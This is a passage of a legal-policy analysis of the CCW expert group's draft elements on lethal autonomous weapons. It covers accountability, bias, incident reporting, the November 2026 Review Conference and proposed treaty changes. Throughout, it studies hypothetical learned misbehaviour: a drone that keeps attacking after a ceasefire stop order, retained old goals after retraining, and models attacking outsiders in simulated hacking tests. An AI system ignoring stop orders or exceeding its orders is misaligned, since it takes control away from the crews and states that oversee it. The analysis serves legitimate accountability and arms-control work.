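The threshold has a practical purpose, because a developer may send out an update every week during a war, and fully reviewing each one would probably delay corrections that make a weapon safer. A workable system would run the comparison automatically after every update and bring in lawyers when the changed labels involve people or protected objects, or when the system responds differently to an order to stop. Replacing the general-purpose model inside a planning system should always lead to a review, even if the screen and the commands stay the same, because the models in the simulated hacking challenges differed widely in how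 often they attacked outsiders.

This comparison is still needed when a human approves an update. An officer who installs retrained software has authorised the change, which satisfies the clause on changes by the system, but the officer may not know what the software now does differently. Retraining can also leave an old goal partly in place, as it did in Brown and Young's mazes, so engineers who test only the new task could miss the remnants of the old one.

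A weapon's effects can also change without the weapon being modified, as Shaya's tests on new scenes suggest. An army that moves a reviewed drone from farmland to a city may therefore have more reason to repeat the review than one that installs a small update. However, the December provision applied only to further development and modifications.

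## Who answers when a weapon acts as nobody intended

If a weapon passes its legal review, stays within its limits and still attacks something that nobody chose, a court can try an individual for a war crime, and the state whose forces used the weapon can owe reparations. The draft refers to both individual and state responsibility but adds little to existing law, so who is responsible depends mostly on how that law treats harm that nobody intended.

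### The paragraphs on responsibility

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 has five paragraphs on the subject. The objections below come from the United Nations transcript of the morning of 2 September 2026.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Objections on 2 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for decisions | States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable, across the weapon's life cycle | The United States wanted to delete the sentence on the life cycle |
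| Individual accountability | States "must ensure" it | Türkiye preferred "should ensure" |
| Unintended engagements | States "should" provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training | The United States wanted to add automation bias |
| Violations | States "must" take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress them | The United States preferred "should" |
| Incidents | States "must ensure" effective internal mechanisms for investigation, reporting and action | Russia wanted to delete the paragraph |

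The sentence on the life cycle matters most for systems trained by machine learning, because people choose the training images and the score used in training years before an attack. Pakistan valued the sentence for making states responsible for the consequences of their decisions as well as the decisions themselves. The United States called it unclear.

In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting in September that the adopted elements include measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations transcript. The wording on individual accountability probably remained strong, because Türkiye's statement of 4 September lists paragraph 42 among those that use "must", and that is the accountability paragraph if the numbering shifted as it did for legal reviews.

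### The case for the narrow reading

Because IHL does not bind machines, a lawyer handling the case of a destroyed fire engine has to look for a person who did something wrong. In den Bosch told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that some therefore want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability.

Criminal law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible when a weapon acts as nobody intended. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge, and its war crime of attacking civilians requires someone to have intentionally directed the attack at them. A crew that sent a drone to hunt rocket launchers did not intentionally direct an attack at civilians, even if the drone then hit some. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted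 if a system killed unforeseeably while nobody could observe it.

Many honest mistakes do not break the law. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops devastate Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. They did not, but in 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because it judged his decision by the information he had, though it convicted him of other crimes. Similarly, if a guidance malfunction sends a well-maintained missile into a house, the attackers have usually not broken the law, provided they took the precautions they could.

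The remedies in this part of the draft (interfaces, instructions and training) fit that picture, because they would not change a recogniser that relies on treelines. A state could also record an "unintended engagement" without finding out whether a crew member, a sensor or a training score caused it.

A phrase that covers every unintended attack, whatever the cause, also covers one that results from a learned goal. The list of remedies is better evidence for the narrow reading than the phrase is, but still limited evidence, because the draft deals with the software in its provisions on testing and bias.

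### What the Pentagon counts as a failure

The United States has used the phrase "unintended engagements" since 2012 in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in January 2023. The policy defines a failure as a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". Its list of possible causes includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, cyberattacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, but not learned behaviour.

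The definition covers learned behaviour anyway, because the list is open-ended and a drone that mistakes a fire engine for a launcher is not performing as anyone intended. A forest with civilian traffic could also count as an unanticipated situation. The policy elsewhere gives machine learning as an example of something that can change a system and so require new tests. That requirement helps with a weapon that learns in service, but not with a false cue the recogniser had learned before testing began.

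The Pentagon defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. In the ceasefire example, the crew no longer intends to attack the launchers once it has ordered the system to stop, so every later strike is an unintended engagement, even though the launchers are military objectives. The December draft doesn't define the phrase, and an American policy cannot settle its meaning for other countries. If the phrase means the same in Geneva, the draft nominally covers goal-directed misbehaviour, but a crew with a clear screen, a good manual and thorough training would still be unable to stop the system.

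### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

A commander can commit a war crime without wanting civilians to die. Additional Protocol I makes "wilful" attacks on civilians a grave breach. In its 2003 trial judgment on Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. By that standard, a commander could be guilty if they had read a report that a drone's recognition software mistakes vehicles near trees for launchers and still sent the drone over a wooded suburb, but probably not if they had carelessly left the report unread.

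The ICC would be harder to persuade. Where its statute does not require a purpose, it usually requires awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which judges have interpreted as near certainty. The loitering munition that searched a 10 km box had a 45% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle on each flight. A commander who knows this and launches one munition can't be certain that it will hit civilians, but one who launches 20 can be almost certain, because the chance that none of them attacks a civilian vehicle is below 1 in 100,000. A prosecutor would want to treat the 20 flights as one attack, while the defence would call them separate attacks. The prosecutor would also have to prove the rest of the crime, for instance that the expected harm was clearly excessive.

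Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes they should have known about. That rule does not apply here, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one.

Scholars disagree about how much of a gap in responsibility remains. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly answer for a sufficiently autonomous weapon, because its programmers cannot predict its choices, its commander cannot control them, and punishing a machine is meaningless. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, replied to critics of such weapons in 2013 that the people who decide to use them remain accountable for that decision. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks holding those people accountable works badly when an enemy has jammed a drone's link, because nobody can then verify what the drone saw or attacked.

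Jamming hides what the drone saw, but test reports and warnings survive. These can help show whether a commander was reckless, which depends mainly on what the commander knew before the launch.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also asks who intended the deaths of the three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, since the drone's operators chose a category of target, not a particular victim. According to the same account, people had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. If the station was a civilian object, attacking it was unlawful from the start. If it was supplying the Ukrainian army, a court would have to ask how much harm to people nearby the operators should have expected. A court could settle both points without knowing how the software worked. The case would be harder if the crew had sent the drone to attack battle tanks and it had selected the petrol station by itself.

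### Türkiye's objection and the chair's reply

Türkiye described that harder case on 2 September. According to the United Nations transcript, it accepted that customary law makes individuals criminally responsible for international crimes. But it considered the law's application unsettled when a system identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention, because someone has to establish which individual is responsible and on what factual basis. Türkiye did not want the text to prejudge this, so it asked for "should ensure" in the paragraph on individual accountability. It could also accept "must uphold", which would not oblige states to achieve a particular result.

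In reply, the chair pointed to traceability, predictability and reliability, terms that the group then apparently dropped. Keeping them would have solved only part of the problem. Good records can show who chose the training images, who approved the drone and who launched it, but not whether any of those people had the state of mind that a crime requires. If they all acted carefully, complete records would show that none of them was guilty.

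Stop Killer Robots (2026) had responded to the same difficulty in March by telling the group that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons, whereas Türkiye responded with a weaker verb. Requiring such control would at least reduce the number of attacks for which nobody is responsible, although it would not help when people formally had control but the system did not respond to their commands.

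### What a state answers for

Türkiye said, however, that nobody disputes a state's responsibility for its own organs, even when they exceed their authority or act against instructions. The expert group had already accepted in its 2022 report, which Digital Watch quotes, that the state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act involving these weapons.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations, with no separate requirement to prove fault. A government whose soldiers launched the weapon therefore can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

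This is a good but limited reply to the narrow reading, because many obligations in IHL include something like fault. An attacker has to do what is feasible to verify a target. A state whose forces did everything feasible has complied with that duty, even if the drone hits a fire engine. Lawyers disagree about whether the state has still breached the ban on attacking civilian objects. It has if the ban is absolute, but not if an honest and reasonable mistake counts as compliance.

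Responsibility becomes clearer once people know about the fault. After investigators trace one strike to the treeline cue, another strike near a forest is foreseeable, and the duty to take precautions requires the army to retrain the recogniser or keep the drone away from such places. Since every copy of the software has the same cue, one strike is enough to alert the army to a fault in the whole fleet. A state would also have a weak defence if its laboratory knew about the cue and nobody told the commander.

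A ceasefire creates obligations separate from the law of targeting. The Hague Regulations of 1907 allow a party to an armistice to resume fighting at once, in urgent cases, if the other party seriously violates the terms. If private persons break the armistice on their own initiative, the injured side may only demand their punishment and, if necessary, compensation. A system that no longer responds to its crew is not a private person, so the enemy could well treat its strikes as the state's own violation and resume fighting, even though the state had ordered the attacks to stop.

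### Payment without fault

States sometimes pay for mistakes without admitting that they broke the law. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims but accepted no legal liability. Relatives also sued companies that worked on the ship's Aegis air-defence system, but an American appeals court rejected the claim in 1992.

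Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposes that states should have to pay for the harm they do to civilians in armed conflict, even when they acted lawfully. *War Torts* (2022), which sets out the proposal, builds on a 2016 article about autonomous weapons. A tort is a wrong that a court remedies with compensation instead of punishment. Under the proposal, the firefighters' families would have to prove that the drone killed their relatives, but not that anyone was careless.

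Liability without fault suits learned errors. It would give an army a financial reason to look for false cues before a strike reveals them, whereas under the law of precautions an army that never looked may find it easier to say it didn't know. States have accepted such liability for a dangerous technology before. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite is liable for any damage it does on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

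The obvious objection is cost, because armies harm civilians in almost every war, while satellites seldom hit anyone. The states that fight most would have the most to lose by agreeing. Some governments might also treat civilian deaths as an expense they can budget for. Because the scheme compensates only civilians, an army would owe nothing if a system ignored an order to stop and destroyed a launcher in an empty desert.

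Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants the companies that build these systems to be liable too, and criticises the adopted report for giving them no responsibility. On 2 September the observer organisation IHLYI asked for due diligence and oversight of private firms, but did not seek new obligations for them. France went a little further and proposed wording that, according to the United Nations transcript, required states to ensure that "persons and legal entities" under their authority or control comply with international law. That would have included contractors, but a firm that trains an image recogniser on badly chosen pictures usually breaks no rule of international law.

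### Bias in the data and in the crew

The draft's paragraph on bias is its most direct description of a learned error. The December version called on states to prevent and mitigate unintended bias "as much as possible", including bias in data sets, and the September version also mentioned AI models. Six governments, including Canada, Germany and Mexico, submitted a working paper on bias in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

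When campaigners discuss bias, they mostly mean bias against people. On 2 September, Stop Killer Robots spoke of systems that reproduce sexism, racism and ableism. A set of training pictures in which launchers nearly always stand beside forests is also biased in the same technical sense. An engineer would look for both problems in much the same way, by checking what the training data leave out.

The United States wanted to limit the paragraph to bias that may increase the risk of a weapon engaging civilians or civilian objects. That wording would still cover the fire engine. Neither wording would probably cover the drone that continues after a ceasefire, since few engineers would call it bias when a score doesn't account for orders to stop, and the drone's targets are lawful.

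Both versions use "should". According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Ukraine wanted "must" because it regards reducing bias as one of the precautions attackers have a duty to take. For learned errors, this is the strongest reading of the paragraph, because it would make correcting the treeline cue a legal duty, at least where feasible. Türkiye was content with "should" because it considers reducing bias a continuing technical effort that cannot guarantee a result.

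A separate paragraph deals with automation bias, or too much trust in a machine. The United States called this "fundamentally a challenge for personnel" and wanted to move it to the paragraph on interfaces, instructions and training. Britain found the suggestion helpful. The suggestion makes sense for a crew that can check the machine against something else. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Patriot crew had very little time to question the classification.

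The crew of a LAWS has fewer chances to doubt the machine, because nobody approves each target. Their trust matters mainly when they decide to launch, and it is reasonable to trust the drone if it has passed 3,000 tests. Telling them to be more sceptical would not help them discover the treeline cue.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

The draft's paragraph on investigations might not have covered either Patriot incident. The December version covers incidents with LAWS "that may involve violations of IHL", and killing one's own side by mistake is not normally a violation. In August the chair narrowed the paragraph further to make clear that a state's investigation mechanisms concern its own use of LAWS. A government that sold a drone would therefore not have to investigate if the buyer's drone hit a fire engine, even if that government was flying hundreds of drones with the same software.

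States could not agree on whether even this much was law:

- Russia called the paragraph an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs.
- The United States and India thought it turned a good practice into an obligation.
- Ukraine regarded the duty to investigate as customary law, and not purely an internal matter.
- Pakistan stressed that the text prescribes no forum or procedure, and that states already have a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations.

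Pakistan's defence also explains why the paragraph is limited. It rests on an existing duty that concerns violations, and no comparable duty exists for near misses. By 3 September the draft mentioned only internal mechanisms, not investigation.

A wrong strike would probably still qualify under the December wording, because nobody can rule out a violation before investigating, but a near miss would not. For example, a drone might select a fire engine and the crew might call it off with two seconds to spare, or a system over an empty field might ignore an order to stop and obey it only 40 seconds later. Neither incident harms anyone or breaks IHL, so the crew may not mention it.

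Mistakes that crews catch in time are the most useful warnings an army can get. If a drone picks a civilian vehicle once in every 500 flights and the crew catches nine out of ten such mistakes, the first wrong strike will come after 5,000 flights on average. If crews reported near misses, the army could learn of the problem after about 500. The delay also matters legally, because precautions depend on what is foreseeable, and an army that collects no reports can keep calling each wrong strike an unforeseeable accident.

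A recommendation with "should" could have covered near misses without creating new law. States could also add one to their own procedures tomorrow.

### The fire engine and the ceasefire

When the drone destroys its first fire engine, the crew and commander have almost certainly committed no crime, because they meant to hit launchers and had good test results. The developers chose poor training images, which is carelessness at most. The state may have breached the ban on attacking civilian objects, depending on whether a reasonable mistake counts as a breach, and it should investigate.

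Responsibility for the strike on the second fire engine depends largely on what the army did after the first. If it found the cue and a commander sent the drone into wooded farmland anyway, the state has failed to take precautions, and the commander could be guilty before a court that accepts recklessness. If it investigated the first strike, blamed a bad sensor and replaced it, the commander is still innocent, but the state's position is worse, because a competent investigation would probably have found the real cause. The narrow reading is therefore wrong as a general account, since existing law does cover learned errors, though mostly from the second one onwards.

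The ceasefire case is different because the harm has little to do with civilians. The crew correctly ordered the system to stop, but it did not. If it then destroys three launchers and kills the people operating them, those people were lawful targets under IHL, so there is probably no war crime and nothing to investigate under the December paragraph on incidents. The state answers to its enemy for breaking the ceasefire, but nothing in the part on responsibility would require it to find out why the system did not stop, or to warn other units that use the same system.

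A small change brings the case back within IHL. Suppose the launcher crews come out with their hands up, the drone's crew sees this and orders it to stop, and it fires anyway. IHL forbids attacks on people who are surrendering, so the incident may involve a violation and the state would have to investigate. The software has the same defect in both versions, and the crew behaves equally well.

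## The legal status of the text and the 2027–2028 mandate

The set of elements is the substantive part of a report, which states do not sign or ratify, so a government that ignores it breaks no treaty. On 3 September 2026, while the text was still open, Portugal's delegate told the group, "We are not codifying or developing new international law," according to the United Nations transcript. France added that the group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. A week later, Panama, which wanted a stronger text, told the preparatory meeting that the elements are not binding and that nobody may interpret them in a way that conflicts with existing law.

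### "Must", "should" and national statements

The text mostly uses "must" for what it presents as existing law, such as legal reviews and the accountability of individuals. It uses "should" for most of the technical measures, including those on testing, training and bias. An army that fields a mission-planning system without testing whether it stops when ordered to has therefore only ignored a recommendation. If the system then fires on soldiers who are surrendering, the state is responsible under IHL, which applies independently of the group's work.

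Rules in a non-binding text can become customary law, which binds states without a treaty, if governments generally follow them because they believe the law requires it. Türkiye tried to prevent this. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, it said that accepting the "must" paragraphs did not mean acknowledging them as settled customary law, and that it joined the consensus on the text as "a technical reference".

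The elements could also influence how people apply existing law, which requires attackers to take feasible precautions. A text adopted by consensus is some evidence of what governments consider feasible, so a state that never tested its drones in realistic conditions would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected it to.

The record also includes the chair's statement that paragraph 25 depends on what a system is capable of doing. Colombia and Ireland told the preparatory meeting that future work should build on both that statement and the paragraph.

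### What the last night removed

The delegations' statements in the United Nations transcript of that meeting show that the adopted text is weaker than the drafts debated in the final week.

| Provision in the September drafts | Statements a week after adoption |
|---|---|
| Ban on using LAWS whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Brazil says the final text fails to recognise this prohibition; the ICRC says a ban on unpredictable systems "was not retained" |
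| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Brazil, Cuba, Ireland and Norway say they are gone |
| Human authorisation of material changes to a mission | Norway says it was not carried forward; France lists limits on such changes among the missing elements |
| Legal reviews after a system is modified | Ireland says they were removed; the United States says the group needs more time on them |

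The first row matters most for loss of control. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye still listed paragraph 32 among the provisions that use "must", so the group probably deleted or rewrote the ban in its closed talks that evening. A weaker paragraph may have replaced it, since France and Spain still found prohibitions in the adopted text.

Existing law still forbids attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. But the argument that a commander may not use a drone whose behaviour nobody can anticipate has lost its clearest support. The clause on changes to a mission was the draft's most direct description of a system exceeding its orders. Türkiye commented on that clause in the afternoon, so it seems to have been removed the same night.

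### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue.

Most of the disagreement was over the second recommendation. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and South Africa were among the states that wanted a mandate to negotiate. In a joint paper on behalf of a larger group, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) had already argued that negotiators could resolve the remaining issues. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument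 on autonomous weapons*. The two counts measure different things, because a state can be ready to negotiate without insisting on a treaty.

The United States had told the preparatory meeting it wanted a multi-year mandate, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. India wanted more time for states to deliberate and compare how they apply the elements. Russia wanted a new mandate for discussions but saw no need for new restrictions.

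*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays accounts of the conference by Politico and NPR. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegations met informally instead. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. According to a Brazilian diplomat, the states that wanted a treaty softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

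Negotiators announced the result at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Stanciuc reports that states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument under IHL, with a report from the expert group due in 2028. The wording does not require the instrument to be legally binding. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the conference left it to the expert group to recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

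It is unclear whether the conference also endorsed the elements. Russia, India and Norway wanted it to, while Panama wanted it only to take note of them. Endorsement would have given the elements more political weight but would not have made them binding.

The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate to begin drafting "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) described the agreement as watered down and attributed this to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel.

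### What the mandate allows

The previous mandate was to "further consider and formulate" a set of elements (UNODA, 2025). The group now has to draft the instrument itself, which is real progress even though the new mandate doesn't use the word "negotiate".

The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly used the same verb when it set up a committee to draft a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention in 2024. But the 2019 resolution specified a convention from the start. The CCW's own work on explosive remnants of war is a closer precedent. In 2002 the parties told a group of experts to negotiate "an instrument", and a year later they adopted a binding protocol.

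But if the expert group continues to decide by consensus, any party can block a recommendation to make the instrument binding. Time is also short, because at its previous rate of ten days a year, the group would meet formally for a total of 20 days in 2027 and 2028.

The reference to IHL could also cause a dispute. A state could argue that this reference excludes rules on failures that violate no existing IHL, such as when a system ignores an order to stop but hits only lawful targets. Another state could reply that CCW protocols are part of IHL, so an instrument "under" IHL can add new rules as well as restate existing ones.

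### The ICRC's proposed additions

The ICRC wants any binding instrument to go further, and in its August working paper it proposed two new paragraphs. The first would ban the development and use of LAWS that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict the use of LAWS to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

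The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of violating international humanitarian law. The weapon would have to distinguish fighters from civilians and from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The second restriction applies to objects whose military use may have ended before the strike.

These rules limit what armies may tell weapons to attack, but do not cover software that attacks something else. The drone in the four test cases looks for rocket launchers, which are military objectives by nature, and its target profile contains no people. It would therefore comply with both additions and still destroy the fire engine or continue after the ceasefire.

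The additions would limit the harm from some learned errors, because armies could no longer use recognisers to decide which people to attack. The first addition also covers development, which the adopted elements no longer mention. Another ICRC demand, a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, concerns software more directly. The ICRC told the preparatory meeting that this ban remains an outstanding issue for negotiators.

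### Whether to go beyond existing law

The case for only restating IHL is partly practical. IHL already applies to every army and weapon, whereas a new protocol would bind only the states that accept it. Singapore told the preparatory meeting that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. Detailed rules could also become outdated, or be read as allowing anything they do not mention.

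Ireland and the ICRC reply that CCW protocols have gone further before. Besides setting reliability figures, the amended mines protocol requires new anti-personnel mines to give a detector a signal at least as strong as that from eight grams of iron, a number nobody could derive from the principles of distinction or proportionality. In 1995 the parties also banned blinding laser weapons before they were in wide use.

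Singapore's concern is serious, but the mines protocol is evidence that technical rules do not necessarily drive the major powers away. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the protocol, although none of them joined the separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

Ireland and the ICRC have the better argument on loss of control. Existing law can deal with a target-recognition system that endangers civilians once someone knows about the fault. It is much less able to deal with a system that keeps operating after a command to stop but destroys only lawful targets. A text that only restates IHL cannot close that gap.

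### Changes that would cover misbehaviour

Some of the useful changes already have supporters. The others are only possibilities, although parts of them have precedents in the CCW.

| Change | Status | Main benefit | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of the four terms | Nottingham University proposed wording; Russia asked for definitions | Makes predictability something an army can test | Several states oppose the terms themselves |
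| Technical annex | Possibility; Ireland cited the engineering rules for mines | Sets test conditions and error limits | Different weapons need different numbers |
| Records of operation | Utrecht University proposed logs; India asked for record keeping | Shows whether a fault is in every copy | Military secrecy |
| Reports of incidents that broke no law | Possibility | Reveals ignored stop orders and near misses | Objections to outside interference |
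| Suspension of a model that misbehaves | Possibility | Stops the next identical failure | Could ground a fleet during a war |

Adding **definitions** would address Russia's complaint and give engineers something to measure. They would do little unless the terms were also restored to a paragraph directing states to act on them. The United States would probably want that paragraph tied to the rules on attack, which would leave out the ceasefire case. The definition of predictability would cover that case if "foreseeable conditions of use" expressly included an order to stop, but this addition is only a possibility.

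A **technical annex** could require tests in varied surroundings and a stop mechanism that does not depend on the learned software. The mines protocol allowed states to postpone some of its technical requirements for up to nine years, which made them easier to accept. The protocol on explosive remnants of war has an annex of voluntary best practice, which is even easier for states to accept. France wants further work on the technical characteristics of tests, and the American proposal for subgroups would give experts a forum for that work. The experts would still have to agree on separate standards for different uses, such as a drone over farmland and a gun that defends a warship.

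States have already accepted a duty to keep records under the mines protocol, which requires them to record where they lay mines so that people can find and clear them later. A drone's log is more sensitive, because an enemy who obtained it could learn how to deceive the recogniser. States could therefore keep their own logs, as Utrecht's proposal allowed.

A requirement to submit **incident reports** internationally would probably fail, since Russia objected even to a paragraph on states' internal investigations. A recommendation that crews report near misses and ignored orders within their own army has a better chance. States could then share general lessons voluntarily. The United States and India have both proposed exchanging information on national practice, though not on incidents, and UNODA records that experts under the mines protocol already discuss matters arising from states' reports.

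A duty of **suspension** would be the strongest of the five measures and the hardest to agree on. Existing law restricts the use of a drone with a known fault that endangers civilians. The new duty would also apply when a system did not follow an order but harmed no civilians. An army that depends on 200 identical drones would be reluctant to ground them all after one incident, and an enemy might try to provoke such incidents. States might accept a narrower duty to suspend the software only for the kind of mission in which the fault occurred, until engineers had corrected it or fitted a separate stop switch.

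Restoring two of the lost provisions may be easier than adding new ones. Ireland and France want to revisit legal reviews of modified systems, and the United States also listed the question of when and how to review modifications as an issue for future work. Because the United States is interested, this is probably the most achievable change. Lawyers would review a system again after engineers retrain it, but this would not help with a fault that was present from the start.

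Norway regretted the loss of the other provision, on human authorisation of changes to a mission. The observer organisation Maat for Peace asked for strict safeguards against systems changing their objectives without direct human authorisation. Even the September version of the provision would not have covered the ceasefire case.

One more sentence could cover it, saying that states should ensure that a system carries out an authorised order to suspend or end an attack, as long as the order can reach it and the attack can still be stopped. This wording is only a possibility, though Ireland's proposal that people remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the operation comes close. The conditions would allow for jammed links and missiles seconds from impact, the practical difficulties Singapore and others raised. States that object to any general duty to keep control during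 an attack would probably still resist it. But the sentence would apply whether the targets were fire engines or rocket launchers, and nobody would have to prove why the software failed to stop.
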